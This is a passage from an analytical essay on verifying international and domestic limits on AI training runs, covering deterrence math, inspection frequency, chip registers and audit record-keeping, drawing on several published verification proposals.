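A company's gain from a forbidden run is mostly commercial, such as a better model than its competitors have or a product released months earlier. Its loss if caught depends on the law. Suppose the run is worth 100 million dollars and the only penalty is a fine of 10 million. The deterrence threshold is 100/110, or 91%, and no affordable number of visits will reach it. If the company would also lose access to chips and customers worth 900 million, the threshold falls to about 10%. A regulator can therefore often do more by raising L than by adding inspections, if courts uphold the penalty.

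No court punishes a state, so its L depends mainly on how the other side responds. In Gan's example, the loss of 1.5 comes entirely from the rival's return to an open race, and it disappears if the rival would rather not return. Gan tests this using the risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At the start of the pause, the leader would prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. The more dangerous the technology, the less a country can rely on threatening to race, and the more it needs some other response.

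The consequences of a false alarm differ just as much. A company may have to stop its chips for a day. At two dollars per chip-hour, that costs $4.8 million for 100,000 chips, which is tolerable once a year but not once a week. Between states, a false alarm could end the agreement. Suppose a compliant country in Gan's example had a 10% chance of a false finding during the response window, and the finding started a race. Deterrence would then require a detection probability of 39% instead of 32%, and the pause would be worth 1.35 instead of 1.5 before monitoring costs. This is one reason the two sides need to have a procedure in place before the first alarm for telling faults from cheating.

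A company's response window ends when the company releases or copies the model, so the window may be little longer than the run. A regulator who wants to prevent the release has to catch the run in progress, which takes frequent checks or automatic monitoring. For states, the window is the time the violator needs to turn secret progress into an advantage. Gan estimates this time at 12 months for a follower with far less computing power than the leader. A follower with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

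### Proposals and current rules

The main proposals for verifying AI agreements cover what inspectors could check in more detail than how often they should check it. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want each country to register its AI chips and let inspectors confirm that a random sample of them is where the register says. If routine visits were too rare for inspectors to notice that an operator had moved chips and used them elsewhere, they would add cameras and guarded perimeters. They would also like to gather chips in fewer buildings, which reduces the fixed cost of visits and lets inspectors come more often.

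Scher and Thiergart also suggest grouping chips, for example 128 at a time, and restricting the connections between groups so tightly that the groups could answer users' questions but not train a large model together. Inspectors would then mainly have to check that the restrictions were still in place, although a single group could still train a small model.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues foresee intensive inspections while a facility is being set up, then return visits at random, when another state demands one, or when the operator wants to replace hardware. Sensors would monitor for tampering between visits. This order seems sensible because a flaw that inspectors miss at the start weakens every later check. Harack and colleagues also note that in nuclear verification, how often inspections must happen to satisfy other states depends partly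 on how long a state would need to build a weapon. Gan's model quantifies the same idea for AI.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues rely on six largely independent layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The three human layers are whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies. If each layer had a 20% chance of exposing a violation and all six were fully independent, at least one would expose it 74% of the time. The human layers are especially useful because they can also reveal undeclared facilities, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

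Much of the technology is still missing. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and they consider the human layers the most readily available. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centers but could after five years of serious effort. The goal in the working draft is a system built from existing parts within weeks or months, but the draft is a first design, offered so that others can find its faults.

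Domestic rules have so far focused on developers' reports and tests. Scher and Thiergart cite the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order as rules in which the size of training runs matters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

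Such audits mostly check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, and a fixed yearly date may be adequate for that. A fixed date would be poor for finding forbidden runs unless the law also required records. The table shows the results of one yearly audit of 100 chips for the earlier example, in which a run uses 1% of the chips for three months.

| Yearly audit | Detection probability |
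|---|---|
| Known date, no records | 0% |
| Random date, no records | 16% |
| Known date, three months of records | 0% |
| Known date, a year of records | 63% |

If records go back only three months, the operator finishes the run in spring and waits for the audit in December. A full year of records would cover a run in any season, and an auditor who checked 300 chips instead of 100 would catch the operator 95% of the time. A legislature that insists on annual audits should therefore require operators to keep tamper-proof records for at least a year.

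### Missing chips, secrets and unknown payoffs

All these probabilities hold only if the inspector has a complete list of chips. If 5% of a country's chips are missing from the register and a forbidden run needs only 1%, the government will use the missing ones. Random checks of registered chips will then never find the run, even if the inspector raises the detection probability at declared sites from 50% to 90%.

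Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of the millions of AI chips that already exist. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Shavit says many older chips lack the security features his scheme requires. The scheme would also have to exempt some chips used for other work, such as climate modelling, until there is a reliable way to tell that work from AI training.

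Inspectors who sample chips from the register can check whether the listed chips exist, but they cannot find unlisted ones that way. They should therefore also pick racks at random and look up every chip they find there in the register, as auditors do with stock in warehouses. This works only in buildings they know about. To find chips elsewhere, they need sales records, intelligence and informants, and extra money is often better spent on these sources than on more samples.

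Firms can also split a forbidden run, perhaps on their government's orders, so that each contributes only a few chips. Shavit would treat them as a single operator and sample from their combined stock. This requires many more checks, and he thinks it is feasible only for the largest runs.

Inspections also expose secrets. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned to attack his regime. Shavit suggests taking the selected chips to a neutral site, once the operator has removed any sensitive storage, so that inspectors stay out of the building. In the working draft's system, even a deliberate malfunction could leak one bit of information to the inspector, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

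Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the damage from exposed secrets. In his example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out the pause from the start. If a government values its secrets as highly as the inspectors' budget, it will refuse an agreement that looks acceptable when only monitoring resources are counted. Secrecy also adds to the fixed cost of each visit, which favours fewer visits with larger samples. Audits of committed records, if they work as intended, would avoid much of this cost.

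Nobody knows the gain g and the loss L for a real government, but the inspector can say which governments a given plan would deter. A detection probability of 32% is enough if the loss is at least 2.1 times the gain, and 90% is enough if the loss is at least a ninth of the gain. With the same number of chips checked per visit, reaching 90% takes six times as many visits. That is a large difference for inspectors who have to travel, but a modest one for an automated audit that picks 230 records instead of 39. Where records are reliable and audits are cheap, the inspector can plan for a government that has much more to gain than to lose.
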